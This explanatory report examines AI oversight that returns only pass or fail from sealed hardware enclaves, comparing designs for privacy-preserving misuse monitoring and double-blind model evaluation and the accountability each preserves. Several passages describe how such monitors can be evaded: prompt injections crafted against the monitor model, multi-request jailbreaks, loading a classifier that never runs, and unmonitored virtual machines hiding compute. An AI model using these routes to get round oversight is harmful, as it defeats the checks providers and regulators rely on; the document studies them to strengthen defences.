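# What accountability is lost when AI oversight reports only pass or fail

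## What does it mean for oversight to report only a verdict?

In verdict-only oversight of AI systems, the evidence stays where it is and the overseer receives only a decision, such as pass or fail. The evidence might be people's conversations with a chatbot, the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), the questions in a safety test or a data centre's logs. There is usually a good reason to keep it from the overseer, because conversations can contain trade secrets and medical histories, and anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. So a program called the monitor, often an AI model itself, examines the evidence inside a sealed environment and sends the overseer its verdict.

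People with secrets to protect may accept an AI check that reports only a verdict, even if they would refuse a human inspector who had to read everything. But the evidence is then also unavailable to anyone who later wants to dispute the decision or find out why it was wrong.

A drug company, for example, pays an outside provider for access to an AI model. Its chemists discuss unpatented compounds with the model, so the company has asked for zero data retention, contract terms that bar the provider from storing a customer's prompts and outputs. The provider wants some assurance that nobody at the company is working towards a chemical weapon. These aims conflict because, as Rinberg explains in *Auditor in a Box* (2026), a provider under zero data retention can check only one query at a time, so it cannot detect a set of questions that look innocent individually but are dangerous together.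 The two sides therefore compromise. The conversations go, in encrypted form, to a monitor that runs in a sealed part of a computer and reads them together. For each batch, the provider receives only the word "pass" or "fail", and it suspends the account on a fail.

The monitor can produce a false positive by failing a toxicologist's legitimate questions, or a false negative by passing a chemist who is designing a weapon.

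### How an enclave works

The sealed part of the computer is called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. The hardware isolates it so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read its contents. Encryption has protected stored data and data in transit for years, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that this protection did not cover data being processed. When a model processes a prompt, the prompt sits in memory as plain text, where whoever controls the machine can read it.

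*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the hardware features that close the gap. The first is isolation. The processor reserves a region of memory for the protected program and blocks all other software from it, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which cloud companies use to divide one machine among many customers. Most of a computer's memory sits on separate chips, and somebody could tap the wires in between, so the processor encrypts data before sending it out. It generates the key itself and holds it where no software can reach. The operator still manages the memory but can see only encrypted data and the pattern of addresses the program accesses.

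Isolation and encryption would be of little use to the drug company if it could not tell what program was running inside, so the hardware also measures the software. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a large number calculated from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different number. The chip combines these hashes into a running record, and the final value identifies everything from the first start-up code to the monitor.

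The chip then has to provide evidence to someone far away that the record is genuine. Its manufacturer has built a unique secret key into it, and the chip signs the measurement and details of its hardware and firmware with a key that traces back to that secret. The result is an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of exactly which software an enclave is running.

An attestation is useful only if someone checks it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, separates the party that compares the evidence with reference values from the party that relies on the outcome. In the example, the drug company's software performs both roles. Before sending any conversations, it compares the hash in the attestation with the hash of the monitor that the two sides agreed on, then encrypts the conversations so that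 only that enclave can open them. The provider runs the same comparison to make sure nobody has substituted a monitor that always answers "pass". *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) adds that outside auditors can later check what ran on a given day if public logs preserve the attestations.

A large monitor also needs graphics processors, which have their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways of extending the enclave to cover them. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, can form an enclave themselves and produce their own attestations, while others have to be attached to the enclave on the main processor. Companies already sell AI services built this way, and according to Miller, OpenAI was testing one in November 2026. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation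 in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, argue that the hardware does not resolve the privacy objection for encrypted messaging.

### What attestation proves

An attestation shows which code ran, but not whether the code's judgement was right. The enclave guarantees that the code runs faithfully but is, in Rinberg's phrase, "agnostic about what gets executed". If the monitor mistakes a study of antidotes for weapons work, the attestation is still valid, because the agreed program ran unaltered on the agreed data.

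Somebody therefore has to examine the program itself, which Gloria Z counts among the tasks the hardware doesn't do. A reviewer can learn a good deal about what ordinary software will do by reading its source code. But if the monitor is a neural network, its behaviour lies in its weights, which a reviewer can't read in the same way, so the reviewer has to test how it handles antidotes, pesticides and nerve agents.

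Even the narrower claim that this code ran depends on several conditions. The measurement has to cover every setting that affects behaviour. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, auditing WhatsApp's enclave design, heavily emphasised gaps where an unmeasured option could change what the software did without changing its hash. The chip's maker also has to be honest and careful with its keys, because anyone holding its root keys could sign attestations for software that never ran. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* also mentions this dependence on the maker. Physical attacks have also worked. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a cheap one that defeated the latest protections of all three chipmakers.

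Cryptography offers alternatives to a trusted chip. Secure multi-party computation, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1982, lets parties who distrust each other compute a result from their private data while learning nothing beyond the result. Rinberg notes that the extra computation and communication can be prohibitive. The parties must also specify every step formally, which is far easier for comparing two people's wealth than for judging a conversation.

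A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. It can show, for instance, that a particular model produced a particular answer. According to Gloria Z, producing such proofs slows a model by several orders of magnitude. Rowstron (2026) adds in *Agentic Witnessing* that they suit exact algebraic statements but work poorly for qualitative questions.

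### The five parts of structured transparency

Enclaves are one of several tools for structured transparency, which means letting information flow for an agreed purpose while preventing its use for anything else. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) named this aim in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* and traced its difficulty to three old problems. First, whoever receives a copy of some information can do anything with it. Second, the information someone wants to share usually comes bundled with other information, as when a driver's licence reveals an address to someone who only needs to know an age. Third, if an overseer inspects everything on other people's behalf, someone then has to watch the overseer.

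Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts, and each has a counterpart in the case of the drug company.

*Input privacy* is the ability to process information without seeing it. The enclave makes this possible because the monitor processes the conversations while the provider and the cloud company see only encrypted text.

*Output privacy* means that the recipient of a result cannot infer the hidden data from it. Here the parties rely on an output limit, a code-enforced rule about what and how much may leave the enclave. In the example, the code releases one of two words. How much those words can reveal also depends on how many questions the provider may ask.

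*Input verification* checks where the data came from and whether anyone has altered it. It is easy to overlook, but even a flawless monitor's pass is worthless if the conversations it read were doctored. In Rowstron's design, the data owner commits in advance to a hash of every file, and the audit stops if a file later fails to match. This catches changes made during the audit but not files the owner removed beforehand. The provider in the example likewise needs separate assurance that the enclave received all the conversations.

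*Output verification* concerns the processing itself. Attestation covers part of it by tying the verdict to the agreed monitor. Trask and colleagues also count an outside auditor's test of whether a credit-scoring algorithm treats people fairly as output verification, which attestation does not cover.

*Flow governance* determines who may change the rules. Rinberg has both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, steps and outputs, so that neither can alter it alone. For the drug company, this matters as much as secrecy. If someone rewrote its instructions, the same classifier that searches for weapons work could search for employees' political views, and under ordinary monitoring the customer would never see the change. Rinberg's sample plan begins by checking the provider's instructions against a published monitoring policy, and nothing else runs unless they conform.

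None of the five parts specifies how much information the output should contain. Trask and colleagues define the aim by who should know what, when they should know it and what they may do with it, and they leave the answers to each system's designers. One of their examples produces a single bit, since a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. But their hospital example releases statistics, and a secret ballot, which they also count as structured transparency, gives the public the whole tally and hides only who voted for whom. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) discusses a case close to the drug company's, in which the owners of therapy apps that use language models need to check quality without learning anything about a particular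 user. A report could meet that goal and still contain more than a verdict.

The drug company and the provider could thus agree that the provider receives "fail", the company receives a written reason, and an independent reviewer receives the messages in question. This would fit the framework as well as a bare verdict does. Reporting only pass or fail is a choice about who should know what, and somebody has to justify that choice.

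Unbundling a fact from the details around it can also make the fact harder to verify. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* describes an imaginary licence that bears only the word "YES" and raises the question of how a police officer could verify it. On a real licence, the photograph and other details make the date of birth believable. A cryptographic signature can instead show that the card is authentic, and attestation can show where a verdict came from, but nothing has yet replaced the details as evidence that the verdict is sound. Trask and colleagues themselves warned that some privacy technologies could bring "decreased accountability", which people would have to address by other means.

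### Accountability as an exchange

What a pass-or-fail verdict leaves out depends on what accountability requires. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union's institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens distinguishes this from transparency, because publishing information helps a forum but does not ensure that any particular forum scrutinises the conduct, and an account that nobody can question is only a "monologue without engagement".

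In the example, a fail leads straight to a penalty, without the exchange of questions and justification that Bovens puts in between. The provider can suspend the account, but it has no facts to ask about. The company would gladly justify its conduct if it knew which conduct was at issue.

The provider is an actor too. The company answers to it for what the company's chemists do, while the provider answers to the company, and perhaps to a regulator, for suspending an account wrongly or leaving a dangerous one open. Other people wrote the monitor's instructions, trained it and ran the machine. With so many people involved, outsiders find it hard to work out who contributed what to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The monitor cannot be held accountable in their place, because nobody can penalise a program in any sense that matters to it. A forum therefore has to reach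 the people who chose the monitor and acted on its output.

Bovens offers no checklist for AI monitors, but four practical capacities follow from the definition and from the purposes that Bovens gives for accountability.

One is appeal. If the forum must hear a justification before it judges, the drug company needs to know what the monitor flagged and be able to explain itself to someone who can change the result.

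Accountability also involves investigating incidents. Bovens expects explanations most when something has failed, and asks whether a forum has enough "inquisitive powers" to uncover abuse. Olsen (2015), quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, likewise includes establishing facts and assigning causality in the meaning of accountability. If a chemist builds a weapon after months of pass verdicts, investigators will want to know what the monitor read during those months.

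The need to correct the monitor follows from what Bovens calls the learning perspective, which judges an accountability arrangement by whether it gives officials the feedback and incentive to improve. Developers get no feedback from a mistaken verdict they never see.

The last capacity is outside audit. Bovens assigns a large role to audit offices, inspectorates and ombudsmen, who are independent of the officials they examine. An auditor with that independence has to be able to test the provider and the monitor as well as the drug company, or no one is checking the overseer.

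### What leaves the enclave and what stays inside

What an enclave releases is separate from what it keeps, though discussions of these systems often confuse the two. An enclave that releases only one bit can then erase the conversations, or it can keep them, along with the monitor's instructions and reasoning, in a sealed log, an encrypted record that people can read only under conditions fixed in advance. On the day of the verdict, the provider cannot tell the difference. But when the drug company appeals or the police arrive six months later, an enclave that erased everything has no record for anyone to examine.

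Rinberg proposes this separation of retention from access. The provider stores the conversations, encrypted with a key that only the enclave holds. Rinberg concedes that this is no longer zero data retention, because the logs exist and poor security could expose them. A customer can therefore reasonably insist on erasure, but it should know that avoiding this risk means giving up a future remedy.

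Rowstron, who works at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, combines a very narrow release with very full retention. An AI auditor in an enclave examines a private body of data, such as a company's source code, and may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Meanwhile the owner of the data keeps an "evidence locker" of every exchange with the auditor, and at the end of the session the auditor writes out its reasoning and encrypts it so that the owner alone can read it. To stop anyone from rewriting the history, both sides maintain a chain of hashes:

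H(i) = hash( H(i−1), q(i), a(i) )

Here q(i) is the auditor's i-th request for data, a(i) is the answer it received, and H(i−1) is the previous link. Each link depends on all the earlier ones, so altering an old answer changes every later value, and the two sides' signatures no longer match.

The chain protects the record, but the owner holds the key to the locker that contains it. A company with an undeserved fail could open its locker before a judge, but a company that had cheated to pass would prefer to keep it shut, so Rowstron expects legal compulsion to play a part. A remedy therefore requires both keeping the evidence and a rule about who can have it opened.

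In the drug company's case, the enclave could output anything from a single bit to everything the monitor saw.

| Output | What the recipient would see | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | "Fail" | Grounds for action, but none for discussion |
| A few fixed answers | "Unsure" | A way to tell doubtful cases from clear ones |
| A score | 0.62 out of 1 | The means to rank cases and adjust the threshold |
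| A reason | "Repeated questions about stabilising a nerve agent" | Something the company can answer |
| An excerpt | The messages behind the reason | A check of the reason against the actual words |
| The full record | All conversations, with the monitor's version, instructions and reasoning | The chance to repeat the assessment and find what the monitor missed |

A monitor that reports a single bit gives the same answer whether it barely crossed its threshold or was nearly certain. Rowstron's experiments suggest how often that could matter. An AI agent questioned the enclave's auditor about 21 published codebases, then condensed what it had learned into one-word answers to five questions. Rowstron then repeated this with the wrong research paper for each codebase. The answers to the two questions that compared code with paper were now all "no", as they should have been. But 18 answers to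 the other three questions also changed, although those questions concerned only the quality of the code, which was the same. Most of the changed answers seemed to be borderline cases. Rowstron suggests reporting probabilities where users need finer distinctions, and warns against relying on the final single word.

Reports higher on the scale are harder to control. A few lines of ordinary code can guarantee that nothing except "pass" or "fail" gets out, but no such guarantee exists for a sentence written by an AI model, which may name the compound the company wanted to hide. Rinberg's sample plan scans any text for personal details and then applies a policy check before releasing it, but such filters can miss things. A written reason may also misrepresent what drove the verdict. The excerpt ranks above it on the scale because a reader can compare the chemist's own words with the monitor's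 description of them.

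## Which AI oversight designs work this way?

Engineers have built or proposed sealed oversight for monitoring and testing. In monitoring, a provider wants to know whether customers misuse its model but has promised not to read their conversations, as with the drug company. In testing, a developer won't share a model's weights and an outside tester won't share the questions. The designs use similar hardware, and few of them report only pass or fail. They differ in what leaves the enclave, what stays on record and who had a say in the rules.

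### Auditor in a box

Rinberg's auditor in a box comes closest to the drug company's arrangement, and its code is public. A language model runs inside an enclave and carries out a plan that both parties have signed. The plan is a set of connected steps. Some are short Python programs, which the parties sign word for word. Others are requests to a language model, and for each, the plan names the exact model and the written principles it must satisfy. The signatures cover the connections as well as the steps, so the provider cannot route an answer around the output filter.

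Agreeing on a plan takes negotiation. A request to flag "work on toxic compounds" would catch every pesticide chemist in the drug company, while a narrower one might miss a weapons programme. Rinberg compares this to drafting a contract, where one side writes and the other amends. He wants software that helps both sides understand how a draft will work on data they haven't seen.

Once the plan is in force, the provider submits a question for the monitor to answer from the conversations. If the question passes the scope check against the published monitoring policy, the model in the enclave applies it to the conversations. The answer must then pass the output filter, which enforces a minimum group size and scans for personal details.

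Limits on the output can be enforced more reliably than limits on the question. Deciding whether a question fits a written policy takes judgement, and a cleverly worded question might get a wrong decision from a model. Fixed code can limit the output to one bit per run even if the model inside has gone badly wrong, but a provider that runs the plan every day still receives a new bit each day.

Rinberg's worked example releases counts instead. A user uploads a batch of chats, and an imaginary lab called OpenBrain may ask only what share of them concerns work and what share is personal. The enclave checks the question, classifies the chats and releases only the totals, with a floor of three. The floor comes from k-anonymity, a privacy rule under which no released group may contain fewer than k records. Here k is three, so the lab should not learn that exactly one chat in the batch was personal.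 But all the chats come from the same user, so the floor protects individual conversations while the lab can still see the user's general habits.

The model in the enclave has open weights, which anyone can download, so both parties can examine the monitor before they accept it. Either party can also practise on a private copy until it finds a prompt injection, text that manipulates the model into giving the wrong answer. Rinberg suggests letting the enclave choose at random among several models, so that the same injection would have to fool them all. Each party could also place its own secret detector in front of the monitor. Because the detector would be unaudited code that reads the other side's data, Rinberg would give it read-only access and let it return only a few bits.

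After a run, a ledger that nobody can rewrite contains records of the plan's creation, the signatures, the data submission, the verdict at each stage and any appeal. It does not contain the questions or the conversations. Appeals also take place inside the enclave.

Rinberg also proposes leaving a monitor of this kind inside an AI company. An outside evaluator would study the company's data and code and decide what to ask, such as whether the company trains on its model's written reasoning. The evaluator would then set up an enclave to output the answer as, say, one bit a week. A reassuring bit would cover only the systems connected to the enclave, so the evaluator would have to return periodically to check the connections and look for activity elsewhere.

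The prototype runs complete plans on real enclave hardware, which is good evidence that the steps work together. It isn't ready for confidential data, because visitors to the demonstration can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and a restart may erase the plans. Nobody with a motive to break the prototype has tried, so there is no evidence yet that the steps would withstand an attacker.

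### Patterns that zero data retention hides

A provider under zero data retention keeps no earlier requests to compare with the latest one, so an attacker can build a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) across several requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation looks like ordinary research by itself, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes, and only the combination suggests an attack.

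Rinberg's answer, which he calls ZDR-lite, is an encrypted store of conversations that only the enclave can open. The customer and the provider first sign a plan that fixes the permitted categories of question, the format of the answers and any minimum group size. The enclave then generates a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt, and a private key, which never leaves the enclave in readable form. The provider encrypts each conversation with the public key as it takes place and stores only the encrypted version. To monitor, the provider sends the signed plan, the stored conversations and its questions into the enclave, which applies the same kind of scope check and output filter.

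The provider encrypts the text, so it has a readable copy at least briefly, and its model had to process the unencrypted prompt to answer it. The attestation covers the monitor but not the computers that served the original request. A customer can verify what the monitor does with the stored copy, but must trust the provider's claim that no other copy exists.

### What providers keep today

Zero data retention has exceptions. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when other companies' software uses its models. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of safety classifiers, and OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if they are needed to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. But if a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps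 the image for a person to review, whatever the customer's settings.

OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models and apply one of two other regimes. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on machines it manages, and no person reviews it unless the law requires that. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can apply when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, people can read content that classifiers have flagged.

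Anthropic offers some business customers an arrangement under which it stores no inputs or outputs except those it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse or harm. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so when no exception applies, it has a verdict on a conversation but not the conversation itself. Ordinary deletion can therefore produce verdicts without evidence, just as enclaves can.

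These terms became a commercial dispute in 2026. Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic told customers that the requirement affected only organisations with zero data retention, including those that used its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Like Rinberg, Anthropic reasoned that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so it wanted safeguards that work on a retained window of data. In a risk report quoted by Channel Insider, it acknowledged that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

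On 19 August OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on its own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it using its own records, and may send OpenAI some of the content to support an appeal or investigation. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web.

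In the drug company's case, OpenAI might learn that a serious alert about chemical weapons had occurred, and the company would learn which messages caused it. This is much more useful than a bare "fail" if the company has an innocent explanation. It is less helpful when the company is the suspect, because the company then holds the evidence and has the most reason to get rid of it. Rinberg's plan needs the customer's signature, but the system OpenAI announced gives customers no veto over what the monitor looks for.

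Anthropic changed course two weeks later. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that enterprise customers had objected to the rule and that a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would eventually give them the protections of zero data retention. According to The Stack, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts under their own retention policies. In November, Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to its list of models that need safeguards of this kind. Both companies have thus concluded that they must be able to examine related requests together, and the argument is now about who stores them.

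### Monitoring built on private inference

ZDR-lite leaves the provider's servers outside the enclave. Gloria Z starts instead from commercial services that already run the model inside an enclave, such as those from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published Gloria Z in June 2026. It was a fellowship project and does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

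An auditor could request the same attestation that the customer's software checks. Suppose the attested software also has to run every prompt through a safety classifier, record the computing resources each run uses, and regularly add a summary to a log that reveals tampering. The check that assures a customer of privacy would then also assure an auditor that the monitor is in place. A second private system, with its own privacy rules, would receive flagged conversations and make the moderation decisions. Together, the two systems would take in prompts and release moderation decisions and summaries of computing work. The company would write the software, and customers and auditors could inspect it and decline to rely on it.

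Gloria Z's case for this approach is partly economic. Companies are building private services because customers want them. To do this, they have to solve many of the problems an auditor would face, such as covering graphics processors and proving which code is running. Overseers could then add requirements to existing infrastructure instead of persuading companies to install an expensive system for no commercial benefit.

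One obstacle is that loading a program doesn't guarantee that it runs. A machine could load the agreed classifier, include it in the attestation and never send it a prompt, unless the measured start-up software enforces its use. Another is that an attestation describes a single virtual machine, one of the software-defined computers into which an operator divides its hardware. The operator could start a second one, with no monitor, on the same equipment. Gloria Z works out what this could hide in a data centre with 10,000 processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, if 1% of the capacity went unreported:

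0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

MIRI's proposed treaty sets its strict threshold at 10^24 operations, so the gap is serious for agreements between states. It matters less to the drug company, which can verify the machine that receives its own conversations, than to the auditor, who also has to know about the machines that receive everyone else's.

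### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Testers also have a reason to want an enclave, which can keep their questions from leaking into training data. A model trained on a safety test's questions can score well because it has already seen them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. A tester who uses a developer's ordinary online service sends the developer every question in plain text. The tester could instead ask for a copy of the weights, but developers seldom give those to outsiders.

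OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave for this purpose in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. None of the material was secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Anthropic and the institute each kept their material on their own server and supplied a mock version with the same format but invented content. A researcher used the mocks to write the test, then submitted the code with rules for its inputs and outputs. After both organisations had reviewed and signed the code, GPT-2 and the dataset rows went into an enclave. The researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down and erased what remained.

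The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even though everyone was on the same call and they were testing an obsolete public model on five rows of data. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing the code and agreeing to it.

Two years later, OpenMined's software, PySyft, protected real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, this way. *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details. One tester, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which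 covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together, and one of them starts and pays for an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
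2. Each side requests an attestation and checks that the enclave is running the software it expected.
3. The developer can supply a mock interface to the model, so that the tester can write working code without access to the model itself. If the interface is a standard one, the developer only has to name it.
4. The two sides send their code into the enclave, along with the encrypted weights and questions.
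5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to the recipients that the parties chose in advance. It then shuts down.

Mutual approval is awkward when the code is also secret, because the software that runs a model can reveal how its developer designed it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions are elementary operations from public machine-learning libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none can send data over a network. A program checks that the hidden code keeps to the list. The reviewer can then be confident that the code won't leak the questions, without learning what it computes.

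The pilot fell short of this. Gemini's software contains proprietary functions that the team found too difficult to replace, so AVERI could not have all the code inspected or checked against a list, a limitation it knowingly accepted. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because the process requires private signing keys. The participants also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

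These limitations matter because of the assumption behind the method. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy if its user believes that the cloud company and the chipmaker are unlikely to collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model under test. The 2024 trial, by contrast, used Microsoft's cloud, and neither Anthropic nor the British institute ran the machine. AVERI was much better protected than if it had sent Google its questions in plain text, but it still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests.

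The pilot also released more than a verdict. The overview in *Double Blind Evals* describes the tester receiving aggregate metrics, but in its account of the experiment, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them, so AVERI could check every grade against the actual answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. If AVERI had graded an acceptable answer as harmful, Google would have had no transcript to support an objection. *Double Blind Evals* reports no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety.

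It mostly took human effort, as in 2024. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They used a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models would need many, with protected connections between them. The US standards agency NIST has also arranged to use PySyft for evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

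### Attestable Audits

A tester may also want to prove a result to outsiders. In August 2026, nobody outside the pilot could check that the Gemini they were using was the one AVERI had tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a way to make such a check possible. An auditor and a regulator agree on a test, which the developer does not see. The developer's model and the auditor's test go into an enclave encrypted, and the enclave produces a single aggregated result. It publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

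When somebody later uses the model, a new enclave confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log. The enclave returns each answer with signed evidence that the audited model produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use this evidence in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had been audited.

They built a prototype with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a public model. The enclaves they rented from Amazon had little memory and no graphics processor, so they compressed the model and ran it on an ordinary processor. They then sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor.

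| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens, or pieces of text, per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost. Most of the remaining difference came from running without a graphics processor, which made the prototype about a hundred times slower. At these prices, running the prototype in the enclave cost 48 times as much as running it on the graphics processor. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that matches the ratio between the two setups without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to around five times with graphics processors that support enclaves, a much more cautious estimate than the 5% in *Double Blind Evals*.

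The protocol lets a developer have a compressed model audited and then offer the full model to the public, with proof that the compressed model came from the full one. An attested score for the compressed model is only an approximate guide to the full one, because models with a common origin can behave differently. In this experiment, their accuracy on the multiple-choice test differed by more than six percentage points, partly because the compressed model also used a different context size. Faster hardware would reduce this weakness.

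Each enclave session starts with blank memory and has no permanent storage, so only the result, the hashes and the attestations survive in the log. Anyone who doubted a score could check it only if the developer had kept the model and the auditor had kept the questions. The hashes would then show whether these were the same model and questions used in the test.

### Which designs release a single bit

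Of these designs, only the auditor in a box can have a rule that limits its release to one bit, and the parties have to choose that limit.

| Design | What comes out | What remains afterwards | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor in a box, worked example | Counts of work and personal chats | A ledger without the chats | Both parties sign |
| ZDR-lite | Whatever the plan allows, down to one bit | Encrypted conversations and the ledger | Both parties sign |
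| Private Safety Processing | Category and severity for OpenAI, a full alert for the customer | Conversations in the customer's storage | OpenAI |
| Gloria Z's proposal | Moderation decisions and workload summaries | A log of computing work | The company, subject to inspection |
| 2024 trial | Test results for one researcher | A log of actions, and each side's own material | Both organisations approve the code |
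| 2026 double-blind evaluation | Model outputs for AVERI to grade | AVERI's prompts and outputs | Both parties approve, though some code stayed hidden |
| Attestable Audits | One aggregated score | The score, hashes and attestations | The auditor and a regulator |

A regulator could turn a score into a pass or fail after it leaves the enclave. If the pass mark on the multiple-choice test were 60%, the Llama prototype's 51.4% would be a fail. The developer would still know it had missed by more than eight points, and other people could use the public log to argue that the mark was too high. If the enclave instead applied the same pass mark internally and released only "fail", it would withhold both the margin and the information people need to question the threshold, even though the hardware, model and test were identical.

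## How much confidentiality does a one-bit answer buy?

Releasing "fail" without the score makes sense only if the score, or the evidence behind it, is worth hiding. When outsiders test a proprietary model, both sides usually have something to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict using four sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

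P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side then needs something that the other would rather not show.

### Whose secrets the design protects

A model's weights are usually its owner's most valuable secret. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and point to growing concern that stolen weights could threaten national security. Owners also hide architecture and training methods because competitors could copy them, and details of safeguards because they would help people get around them. Training data may contain private material from users of the owner's other services. But an owner may also keep its data secret to defend against copyright claims, and an enclave hides the data whatever the motive.

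Evaluators worry that their questions will end up in training data. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set for this reason and held back the fully private questions. Questions about cyberattacks may also contain information that a government wants to keep secret. Even the scoring method can be sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. They suggest the software could not have been so precise if the company had known less about the procedure.

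A customer may not own the secrets in its users' conversations. A law firm's chats contain its clients' confidential information, which it can't disclose just to reassure an AI provider. States have the most to lose from disclosure, since the inspector who reads a data centre's logs may work for a rival government.

### One run, one bit

As with the auditor in a box, if fixed code releases only "pass" or "fail", that output can leak at most one bit per run, however the monitor behaves. Nobody has to predict what the monitor might try to disclose.

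*A New Approach to Practical Active-Secure Two-Party Computation* (2012), a cryptography paper, gives a way to measure how much each leaked bit helps an attacker guess a secret of τ random bits. Without help, the attacker succeeds with probability 2^(−τ). An attacker who learns s of the bits succeeds with probability 2^(s−τ), so each bit doubles the chance. For a 20-bit secret, learning one bit raises the chance from 1 in 1,048,576 to 1 in 524,288.

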